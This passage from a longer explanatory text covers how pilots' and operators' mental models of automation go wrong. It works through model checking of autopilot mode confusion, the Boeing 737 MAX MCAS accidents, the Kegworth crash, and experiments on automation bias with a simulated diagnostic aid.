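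A test pilot in a simulator is much more like an airline pilot than a few lines of code are, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible scenarios. The model checker covers all of them, but with a much cruder model of the pilot. Rushby points to experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where searching a simplified model completely generally finds more problems than testing the real system partially. He wanted designers to use the method alongside experiments with pilots.

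### A climb that did not stop at 5,000 feet

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared it to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the control panel, which armed a function called altitude capture. While capture is armed, the autopilot climbs only as far as the selected altitude. The captain also selected vertical speed mode and a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute.

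At 4,000 feet he switched to a mode that climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to enter a separate mode for levelling off, which disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode, now with no altitude limit on the climb. As the aircraft passed its target, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

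The captain detected the error from the altitude and corrected it, but he misdiagnosed it. Capture had armed, and his own turn of the wheel had cancelled the level-off. The only sign of the danger was a small window on the mode display that had gone blank. Nobody could have read that in a tenth of a second, so better knowledge of the autopilot would probably not have prevented the error in this case.

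To analyse the event, Rushby reduces the autopilot to two variables. One is the pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs or holds its height, and has four values: vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off and altitude hold. The other is whether capture is armed. He leaves out the actual speeds and altitudes because they don't affect which mode follows which.

Six inputs can change these variables. Four come from the pilot, who can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press the capture button, which arms capture if it is off and disarms it if it is on. The other two occur when the aircraft nears the selected altitude and when it reaches it. If capture is armed when the aircraft nears the altitude, the autopilot starts levelling off and disarms capture. When the aircraft reaches the altitude, the autopilot switches to altitude hold if it was levelling off or if capture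 was still armed.

The pilot's model has only one variable, whether the climb has a limit. Pressing the capture button switches the limit on or off, and reaching the altitude ends it, but getting near the altitude changes nothing. A pilot with this model may well know that a levelling-off mode exists, but regards it as a detail of how the autopilot works.

The autopilot will stop the climb if capture is armed or if it is already levelling off. Rushby's condition is that the pilot believes the climb has a limit exactly when either is true. Murφ, a model checker from Stanford University, found a violation in about a quarter of a second.

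| Input | Actual pitch mode | Capture | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Off | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Off | **No** | **Yes** |

This sequence reproduces the captain's mistake without the airspeed mode, which is therefore irrelevant. No shorter sequence produces a mismatch. After the third row, the two models still predict the same aircraft behaviour, but the reason has changed from armed capture to the levelling-off mode, and the pilot's next action removes that reason.

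### Repairing the design

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had earlier found the same problem by manually examining a formal description of the autopilot. They suggested leaving capture armed until the aircraft is holding its altitude. A pilot who selected vertical speed during the level-off would then change only the rate of climb, and the aircraft would still stop at 5,000 feet.

Rushby made this change and ran the program again. It found a new mismatch after only two inputs, when the pilot arms capture and then selects altitude hold. In the repaired design, entering altitude hold by any route disarms capture. A pilot who pauses a climb at 3,000 feet would therefore believe that the 5,000-foot limit was still in force, but the aircraft would climb through it once the pilot resumed the climb. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other desired behaviour, but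 they did not report this case from their manual examination.

Rushby next let altitude hold suspend capture without disarming it. The program then found a third sequence, in which the pilot arms capture, the aircraft gets near the altitude, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The pilot expects to keep climbing, but the autopilot is already levelling off and continues to do so. For simplicity, Rushby made the autopilot ignore the capture button during the level-off. With that change, the program searched all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

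This success comes partly from assuming that the pilot knows when the button does nothing. When the code ignores the button, it also leaves the pilot's belief unchanged. A real pilot who did not know the button was inactive could press it, think the level-off was cancelled, and be surprised again. Rushby also says he had no idea whether his description matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, since he meant only to explain the method.

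He then modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can flip the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many mismatches. He added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. The program then found no case in which the pilot's own action had an unexpected effect. The light therefore carries enough information to correct a lapse of memory, provided the pilot looks at it and takes it in. That is not a safe assumption, given the pilots who stared at the attitude display without noticing the lost glideslope.

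### How experience simplifies a model

Rushby chose his pilot's single belief because it seemed plausible. *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) offers a theory of how pilots form such beliefs. Javaux studied the Boeing 737 autopilot that Sarter and Woods had used and wrote out the 44 rules by which four of its modes arm, engage and disengage. He estimated that the whole autopilot might have more than a hundred rules, or even two hundred.

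Writing them down was harder than he had expected, because the airline's operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong. To finish, he needed a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and simulator sessions. Rushby's method depends on such a list, so it suits tools whose rules someone can specify. A classifier trained on examples has no comparable list of rules for when it will be wrong.

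Javaux proposes that pilots remember the rules in a simpler form than they learned them, mainly because of two processes. In one, frequential simplification, pilots forget a condition that is almost always true. On the 737, pressing the altitude hold button makes the aircraft hold its present height, unless it is following the glideslope to the runway. Pilots use the button several times on a normal flight but hardly ever on the glideslope. They come to believe that the button always works, and when it doesn't, they press it again and again. Pilots can also forget an entire rule if it rarely applies, which is how Javaux explains why some do not know about the mode changes that protect the aircraft's speed.

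In inferential simplification, a pilot notices that several rules are alike, replaces them with one general rule, and then applies it to cases where it is false. When a 737 climbs in level change or vertical speed mode, the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude. Pilots expect the same in go-around mode, which climbs the aircraft away from an abandoned landing. But in that mode the autopilot levels off only if the selected altitude is more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around begins and the horizontal tail is at a suitable setting. Otherwise the aircraft continues to climb. Because the conditions usually hold and go-arounds are rare, frequential simplification also removes the exceptions from the pilot's model.

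Either process could produce the false belief in Rushby's example. A pilot might learn the full rule, that capture limits the climb unless the pilot selects a climb mode after the level-off has begun. Pilots seldom do this during the few seconds of the level-off, so the pilot could forget the exception and come to believe that an armed capture always stops the climb. Alternatively, a pilot might learn from many climbs that turning the vertical speed wheel changes only how fast the aircraft goes up. Applying this rule to the level-off would give the last row of the table.

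The theory would also help to explain why long experience helped the pilots questioned by Mauro and colleagues so little, since ordinary flying would lead pilots to gradually forget the exceptions they were asked about. Javaux called his results preliminary. He relied on instructors' impressions of how often each condition arises, and he mostly explained difficulties that people had already reported. In several cases, though, the theory predicted a difficulty that nobody had mentioned to him, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed it.

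Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, combined the theory with the model checker to analyse an autopilot surprise on the Airbus A320. If the aircraft went too fast while descending at a chosen vertical speed, the autopilot switched to a mode that flew towards the altitude selected on the panel. That altitude is normally below the aircraft, so the descent continued at a safer speed. Late in an approach, however, pilots may already have selected the altitude for a possible go-around, which is above them. If they then extended the flaps too early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed, the autopilot could respond by climbing. This happened several times in airline service.

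Crow and colleagues described the autopilot with six variables and about ten rules, and gave the pilot a model that lacked the rare switch to a climb. The program found the sequence behind the real incidents. Airbus had offered airlines a different protection, in which the autopilot stays in vertical speed mode and adjusts the rate of descent. When Crow and colleagues checked a design of that kind against the simple requirement that a descending aircraft should never switch to the climb mode, they found no violation. Because they knew in advance which surprise they were looking for, their work shows that the method can reproduce a known problem, but is weaker evidence of how well it finds new ones.

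Crow and colleagues also asked how much a pilot can safely forget. In a study for Airbus, Javaux had asked seven instructors and test pilots to rate the conditions for 268 possible mode changes on the A340, from 1 (unimportant) to 4 (very important). For example, a pilot can engage both autopilots at once only if the aircraft is banked at less than 40 degrees. The experts gave this condition an average of 1.5, so a pilot could presumably do without knowing it. They agreed about some mode changes and differed widely about others. Crow and colleagues proposed using a model checker to test whether the knowledge that the experts rated as important was enough.

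### Designs that defeat every plausible model

Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, proposed using this to design new automation. The designer builds a generic model of the operator from the switch positions, the display contents and the operators' manual, assuming that the rules are reasonably simple and regular. If a model checker finds that this model does not match the machine, the designer changes one or both. A program then simplifies the model in the two ways that Javaux described, and the designer checks it again. The cycle ends when the simplified model still predicts the machine's behavior correctly, so that the design tolerates the forgetting that comes with experience. Rushby had not yet built the simplifying program.

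The proposal does not require knowing what individual pilots believe. Rushby argued that most of the surprises in the literature arose because the automation was so badly designed that no plausible model could represent it accurately, not because a pilot had an unusual misconception. An operator can build a model only from the displays, the controls and the manual. If the machine's response depends on a change that these do not reveal, the same action will have different results in situations that look identical, and further study of the visible information cannot help the operator tell them apart.

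In *Autopilot Tutor*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues describe an autopilot that comes close to this. Its mode display showed the same two labels, for thrust and vertical speed, whether the aircraft was going to level off at its assigned altitude or was flying away from it. The vertical speed wheel also had two functions. Turning it before the level-off began changed the rate at which the aircraft approached the assigned altitude, but turning it during the level-off made the aircraft leave that altitude. Nothing on the panel showed which function applied. Rushby describes another autopilot, in which a capture mode that starts by itself near the target altitude complicates otherwise straightforward behaviour.

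Sherry and colleagues nevertheless thought pilots could learn to use their autopilot. They derived the autopilot's rules from its software and built a web-based trainer, which labelled each control with its current effect and gradually removed the labels as the pilot improved. The trainer was meant to teach pilots to work out what the autopilot was doing by combining the mode display with other cues, such as the altitude and speed readings. The paper only announces an experiment comparing the trainer with ordinary manuals, so it gives no evidence that the training worked.

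The disagreement depends largely on what counts as plausible. On the MD-88, the blank window did reveal the change, so a pilot could have an accurate model, but would have to remember what the blank window meant and check it before touching the wheel. Rushby would probably reply that a design should not require this. He suggests that a system may be too complex for reliable use if the simplest adequate model needs many states, but he doesn't say how many is too many, and he gives no count of surprises to support the word "most". He and his colleagues analysed the MD-88, the A320 and the 737, in each case starting from surprises that people had already reported. His argument is strongest where the interface hides the change, because training can't help there until the designer alters the machine or its displays.

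### Trying the predicted conflicts on pilots

Model checking can show that a mismatch is possible, but not how often pilots will encounter it or whether they hold the belief the analyst attributes to them. Rushby accepted that his method also leaves out attention and the difficulty of recalling the right model at the right time.

Some recent work tries to make the modelled operator more realistic. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) starts from cognitive architectures, which are computer simulations of human thinking. It extracts a state machine from the simulation and uses it to plan how the person and the machine should share control. It then runs the simulated person and the machine together to find errors in the state machine and refine it. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) models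 a pilot working with a system that gives alerts about unreliable sensors. The analysis includes a pilot who fails to respond to an alert, to test what happens when the designers' assumption about the pilot does not hold.

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, objected that Rushby's approach requires assumptions about pilots' imperfect knowledge. They assumed instead that the pilot understands the autopilot's logic but may miss a change of state. Their models are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place. One token marks the autopilot's actual state, and another marks the state the pilot believes it is in. A change the pilot makes or notices moves both tokens, while a hidden change moves only the autopilot's. The tokens are then in different places, which blocks any later change that needs both in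 the same place. A program can find these blocked changes without any information about pilots' misconceptions.

The researchers designed an autopilot, found three potential conflicts in it, and tested all three on 10 light-aircraft pilots in a simulator. The pilots knew in unusual detail what to expect. The researchers told them that the automation would behave abnormally and taught them its logic until they could recite it at least twice. During an hour of practice, each pilot met the critical situations, explained them and recovered from them. The 15-minute test flight followed immediately.

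| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met it | Noticed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid excess speed, after an order to level off below another aircraft | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, just before reaching 11,000 feet | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent, because it could not reconcile the speed with the target altitude | 9 | 8 | 1 |

(The paper's discussion counts only one pilot as noticing the first conflict, and says that everyone noticed the third.)

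In the first situation, the pilots had just taken off and were busy entering instructions into the autopilot. They knew it would climb if the speed got too high, but they were not watching for it. In the second, they were close to their target altitude and were watching the altimeter, so they saw that the aircraft was still climbing. Even then, they needed between 3 and 37 seconds to take the first useful action, although they only had to press the autopilot button.

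The third situation combined two hidden changes. Most pilots saw that the aircraft had stopped descending, but only one said afterwards that he had understood why. The others thought the autopilot had failed, although it was following rules they had recited shortly before. The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so it does not show how much the teaching helped. Airline pilots might also have done better. The formal analysis had flagged all three conflicts in the same way and did not indicate that pilots would overlook one and misunderstand another. For the third, Pizziol and colleagues suggest showing the reason for the level-off on the cockpit display, so that the pilot would not have to work it out in flight.

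## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents: correcting a fault without knowing its cause

In 2018 and 2019, the crews of three Boeing 737 MAX flights faced a malfunctioning automated system. At least the first two crews had manuals that did not mention the system, whereas the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator could recite the autopilot's rules before it surprised them. The first crew switched the system off without finding out what it was, and landed safely. The other two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The third crew flew after the US regulator had published instructions for this fault, and appears to have begun following them.

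The main account of the first two flights is KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). KNKT is Indonesia's transport safety committee.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's engineers found that these tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

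Pilots also adjust the stabilizer themselves, which they call trimming, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. To trim, they use electric switches on the control wheel or turn a larger wheel beside the seat by hand.

MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. The pilot could stop or reverse it with the electric trim switches. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS lowered the nose again. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time. If a pilot trimmed back only part of the way, MCAS's next input started with the aircraft already trimmed nose-down.

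The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. When that sensor read much too high, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was in no danger of stalling, and did so repeatedly because the reading stayed high. The same false reading set off the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's, so the pilots received several alerts about speed and altitude that resulted from the fault.

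Boeing had intended every MAX to show a further message, AOA DISAGREE, when the two sensors differed. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the repair for 2020. Lion Air, the Indonesian airline that operated the first two flights, had not chosen the gauge. The message required no action from pilots, but it would have shown them the sensor disagreement that was causing the other alerts.

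KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor the crews' training covered MCAS. The committee told victims' families that this had made it harder for the crews to respond properly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019).

The omission also left experienced pilots with a rule that was no longer always true. On a 737, pulling the control column back normally stops the stabilizer from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to lower the nose even while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing suspended this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Javaux's theory is that pilots forget exceptions they seldom meet, but pilots whose training did not cover MCAS had not been taught this one.

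### The crew that landed

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, but the engineers did not detect the error in their installation test. The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening.

The captain's stick shaker started at lift-off and continued for the whole flight. Alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings differed. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. KNKT thought he may have known that the sensor had been replaced because of earlier instrument faults.

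After the flaps retracted, the automatic trim lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, but the automatic inputs returned. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the controls were too heavy to hold back. After several of these inputs, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down.

The captain then moved two switches to their cutout position. This disconnected the motor that moves the stabilizer, so neither the pilots' electric switches nor any automatic system could drive it. When he moved the cutout switches back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately. He cut the motor off again, and the pilots trimmed by hand for the remaining hour or more.

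Switching the motor back on was a useful test because it showed that something was still driving the stabilizer, though it did not show what. The captain did not need to know the cause, because the switches stop any runaway of the electric trim. As on the phaser panel, knowing what the control was connected to was enough.

The crew worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. None of the three told them to land at the nearest suitable airport, so the captain continued to Jakarta. This was unusual. Boeing had records of 27 flights on 737s between 2001 and 2018 in which the stick shaker had activated. Eighteen of them returned and three diverted, while only five continued, including this one. (The outcome of the remaining flight is unknown.)

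The lack of a diagnosis affected the repair after landing. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, along with a warning light about the pressure that simulates control forces. He left out the stick shaker because he believed the airspeed disagreement had caused it, but the faulty sensor had caused both. He also did not record the runaway stabilizer or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2.30 a.m. with the faulty sensor still in place.

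### Lion Air 610

The next crew took off from Jakarta at 6.20 that morning. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted off, and within 40 seconds the first officer had called out both disagreements. He asked the controller what altitude the radar showed, then reported a "flight control problem".

The captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not respond and later said he could not find the checklist. He started reading it more than three and a half minutes after the captain's first request.

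The flaps had meanwhile retracted, and the automatic trim had lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. For about two minutes after the flaps were further out, the automatic inputs lasted only a second or two at a time. The flaps then retracted again, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of them. MCAS activated as soon as they were fully retracted.

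A pilot who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps up could have kept them extended, but this crew had been given no reason to connect the flaps with MCAS. This is probably the clearest point in the three flights where structural knowledge would have given the crew a correction that the checklists did not.

KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes or so. The crew trimmed the nose back up after each one, mostly from the captain's controls. So they had detected that the nose kept going down, but they never used the cutout switches. The first officer was reading about airspeed and answering controllers, who gave him a series of new headings. The captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger.

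Just before 6.31, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline includes no explanation from the captain of the trimming he had been doing. The next automatic input lasted eight seconds and moved the stabilizer two units, and the first officer trimmed back only a tenth of a unit. As the inputs accumulated, he had to pull on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging with a controller to keep other traffic away, replied "it's ok". The recording ended about a minute after the handover.

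KNKT attributed the crew's difficulties partly to the repeated activations, the number of alerts and the radio calls. The contributing factors reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives also include the pilots' weaknesses in manual handling, checklist use and communication with each other, which instructors had noted in earlier training. Another listed factor is the previous crew's missing log entries, which made it harder for both this crew and the engineers to act appropriately.

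### Ethiopian 302

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes an emergency directive that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued on 7 November 2018. The FAA warned that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and increasing control forces. It instructed pilots to carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure, set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

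Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker started, and the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes unsuccessful attempts to control the aircraft by keeping the autopilot engaged.

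Once the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain trimmed back only part of this input. MCAS activated again, and he reversed all of the second input but not the rest of the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they then used them.

This stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric trim while the aircraft was still nose-down. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, they tried trimming by hand and reported that it did not work. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was now flying very fast. AirlineRatings' *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report* explains that the excessive speed made manual control against the aerodynamic forces extremely difficult.

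About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots' electric switches. The stabilizer moved, so the cutout switches were presumably back in the normal position. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the pilots did not recover.

The crew of 28 October had also turned the motor back on and seen the problem return, but they could still control the aircraft and had time to cut the motor off again. For the Ethiopian crew, the order of the steps mattered more than the choice of procedure, because they needed to trim the aircraft fully with the electric switches and reduce thrust before cutting off the motor. A pilot who knew that MCAS waited five seconds after each use of the trim switches might have understood how to do this, but a clear enough instruction could also have told them.

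| | 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticed the automatic trim after several inputs | Countered the nose-down movements, but did not identify a runaway stabilizer | Discussed the cutout switches after the second input |
| Diagnosis | Found that the captain's instruments were wrong; did not identify the sensor or MCAS | Pursued an airspeed checklist and reported a flight control problem | Chose the right procedure; how far they understood the cause is unclear |
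| Correction | Cut off the motor and trimmed by hand | Trimmed repeatedly with the electric switches until the handover | Cut off the motor with the nose still trimmed down, then apparently restored it |

### How Boeing expected pilots to respond

Like Rushby, Boeing's engineers had to make assumptions about pilots. The 2019 NTSB report is mainly about their assumptions about how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS input.

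Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS input readily and to counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also expected them to trim away the extra control force immediately, and to follow the memorised procedure if the unwanted trim continued. Based on these assumptions, which FAA guidance allowed, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second lowest of four severity levels. This classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements would be.

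Boeing had tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator, but the engineers only moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have moved it and did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. The pilots felt heavier controls and saw the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping. The stick shaker did not activate, and the airspeed and altitude readings did not disagree, so the pilots had far less to diagnose than the airline crews did.

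Boeing also expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but on the accident flights the trim stopped whenever the pilot used the switches and started again five seconds later. The 737 has a speed trim function that routinely moves the stabilizer automatically, most often during take-off and climb. Pilots who had seen the trim wheel turn during many normal climbs might not have considered its movement a sign of failure, though the NTSB did not test this explanation.

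The NTSB observed that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights and did not respond as Boeing had assumed on any of them, including the flight that landed, whose crew recognised the problem only after several activations. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider these effects, to develop better methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and to set standards for displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action. The board compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

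Boeing's redesign of MCAS makes correct diagnosis much less important. The system now operates only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can also override it by pulling on the column, which is what 737 pilots already expected.

### Disagreement about the Ethiopian crew

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause. The report calls that activation "unrecoverable", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

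The American NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, disagreed. It published its own comments (NTSB, 2022) because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. The board accepted that MCAS had made the unwanted inputs, but it wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the board said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

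The French agency, the BEA, also agreed that MCAS had contributed, but it thought the Ethiopian report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, particularly before MCAS first activated. By then the thrust was too high, which made recovery harder.

The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A crew can have the means to save an aircraft even if the designers are wrong to rely on most crews using them in time. The board's chairman stressed in 2019 that its report on the assumptions did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. Whether the activation was unrecoverable depends on the point in the flight. Full electric trim after the first input would probably have left the aircraft controllable, but by the last half minute the pilots were pulling against a badly trimmed stabilizer at very high speed.

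The investigators disagreed despite having the same flight data, and knowing more about what the crew believed might not have settled their argument. Flight recorders store what pilots say and how they move the controls, and investigators have to infer the pilots' beliefs from that. The Lion Air 610 captain may have thought the nose-down inputs were normal speed trim, a result of bad airspeed data, or a fault he could manage by trimming. He would have pressed the same switches in each case. The captain of the earlier flight could explain his reasoning, but only after he had learned that the aircraft crashed the next morning.

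The flights also differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of what each crew knew. The first crew, for example, had a third pilot watching and may have known about the replaced sensor. So we cannot tell from these cases how much a paragraph about MCAS in the manual would have helped, although it is hard to see a good reason for leaving it out.

### Kegworth, and explanations that seem to work

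Both pilots survived a crash near the English village of Kegworth in January 1989, so investigators could ask them what they had believed. A fan blade had broken in the left engine of their British Midland Boeing 737-400. The aircraft shook, and smoke entered the cockpit. The crew thought the right engine was at fault. When they throttled it back, the shaking and the smell of smoke diminished, and they shut it down.

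The improvement was a coincidence. In the process, the crew had disconnected the autothrottle, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle at a lower power. The engine ran well enough during the descent but failed when the pilots needed more thrust on the approach. The aircraft crashed just short of the runway, and 47 people died.

*When mental models go wrong* (Besnard, Greathead and Baxter, 2004) uses the Kegworth accident to explain how a false belief can survive apparent testing. The crew expected the vibration to fall when they throttled back the engine they thought was faulty, and it did. They assumed that throttling back had caused the fall, which made them more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The left engine's vibration gauge still read high, but by then they had an explanation that seemed to work and a diversion to fly. The captain began to review what had happened, but a radio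 call interrupted him.

At Kegworth, the crew's wrong mental model appeared to work for about 20 minutes. The Lion Air maintenance records look rather similar. Besnard and colleagues analysed only the Kegworth accident, and in hindsight, so they could not estimate how often wrong models appear to work.

The original left sensor had an intermittent fault. In the days before the accident, engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reconnected plugs and reset circuit breakers. Several times the system then passed its test and they released the aircraft, but the fault returned on a later flight. An engineer who resets a breaker and sees the next test pass has some reason to think the reset worked. After the 28 October flight, the aircraft also passed the tests that followed the flushing and cleaning in Jakarta. It took off as Lion Air 610 less than four hours after the engineers released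 it.

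## Plant operators whose fault-finding aid names the wrong fault

The crew at Kegworth reached their wrong diagnosis by themselves, but operators in process plants can also get one from a diagnostic aid, software that names the fault and may propose a repair. The operator has to decide whether to believe it. Accident investigators can seldom tell what an operator looked at before deciding, so psychologists in Berlin studied the decision on a simulated plant that records every reading the operator opens.

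### A plant that records every check

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the simulation, AutoCAMS, which represents the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. It normally runs automatically, but occasionally one of nine malfunctions, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open or a sensor that fails, disrupts the oxygen or nitrogen supply.

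A master alarm then lights up and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the malfunction and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected supply by hand. If the repair was correct, the light turns green. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator has to keep the supply steady and try again.

The aid displays a diagnosis along with the alarm. The operator can check it against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent history, but each of these appears only when the operator clicks on it, and disappears after 10 seconds. The simplest diagnoses can be checked with two readings, and harder ones with three or four. The hardest faults have symptoms that fit two diagnoses. To find out which is right, the operator has to open two readings and adjust the plant twice to see how it responds, much as an operator of the phaser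 panel had to try the other accumulator. While checking, the operator also has two small side tasks to do, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears.

The Berlin group used this set-up to study automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is following a tool's advice, or failing to act because the tool reports nothing, without adequately using other evidence. Following wrong advice is called a commission error, and missing a problem that the tool did not report is called an omission error. Complacency is checking a tool less often than its actual reliability warrants. Counting errors is a poor way to measure complacency, because a complacent operator is more likely to follow wrong advice but may go years without making an error when the advice is nearly always right.

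With AutoCAMS, the researchers measured how thoroughly operators verified a diagnosis by recording their checks. For each fault, they listed the readings and adjustments needed to verify the diagnosis beyond doubt, then counted how many the operator completed between the alarm and the repair order. An operator who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75%. A looser version of the score also counts readings that are useful but not necessary.

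The standard here is a full check of every diagnosis, which is stricter than the definition of complacency requires. In the first of the 2012 experiments, the aid was right about 18 of 19 faults, and the main consequence of a wrong repair order was some extra time controlling the plant by hand, so skipping an occasional reading might have been reasonable. However, the researchers had explicitly warned participants to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, so a low score does show that a participant did not follow this instruction.

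### Opening the right reading and missing what it says

The participants in that experiment were 56 engineering students. They learned the plant in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all passed a test on identifying and managing its faults. The next day, 14 worked without the aid throughout. The other 42 worked with it for three 40-minute blocks, and it gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the third.

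Thirteen of the 14 students without the aid identified that last fault correctly, but 18 of the 42 with the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. The researchers had assigned students to the groups at random after identical training on the plant, so most of those 18 could presumably have found the fault without the aid. They had the kind of structural model that helped so much on the phaser panel, but it did not stop them from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

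Of the 18 students who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so a failure to check explains fewer than half of the errors. On average, students using the aid completed 93.5% of the necessary checks, and this figure held steady across blocks. Over time they dropped readings that were useful but unnecessary, which saved effort without weakening the check. They were a little less thorough when checking took more work, completing 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex.

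To look for an explanation, Manzey and colleagues compared how long the students spent on each reading. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply on that fault, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. This is consistent with people clicking through the checks out of habit without taking in what they showed, like the pilots who looked straight at the display for minutes after the glideslope signal had gone. The timing can't show that looking longer would have helped, because the students who slowed down may already have noticed that something was wrong.

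The second experiment tested the idea more directly with 88 participants, again engineering students. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not completed the necessary checks. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew about all the contradicting evidence but followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

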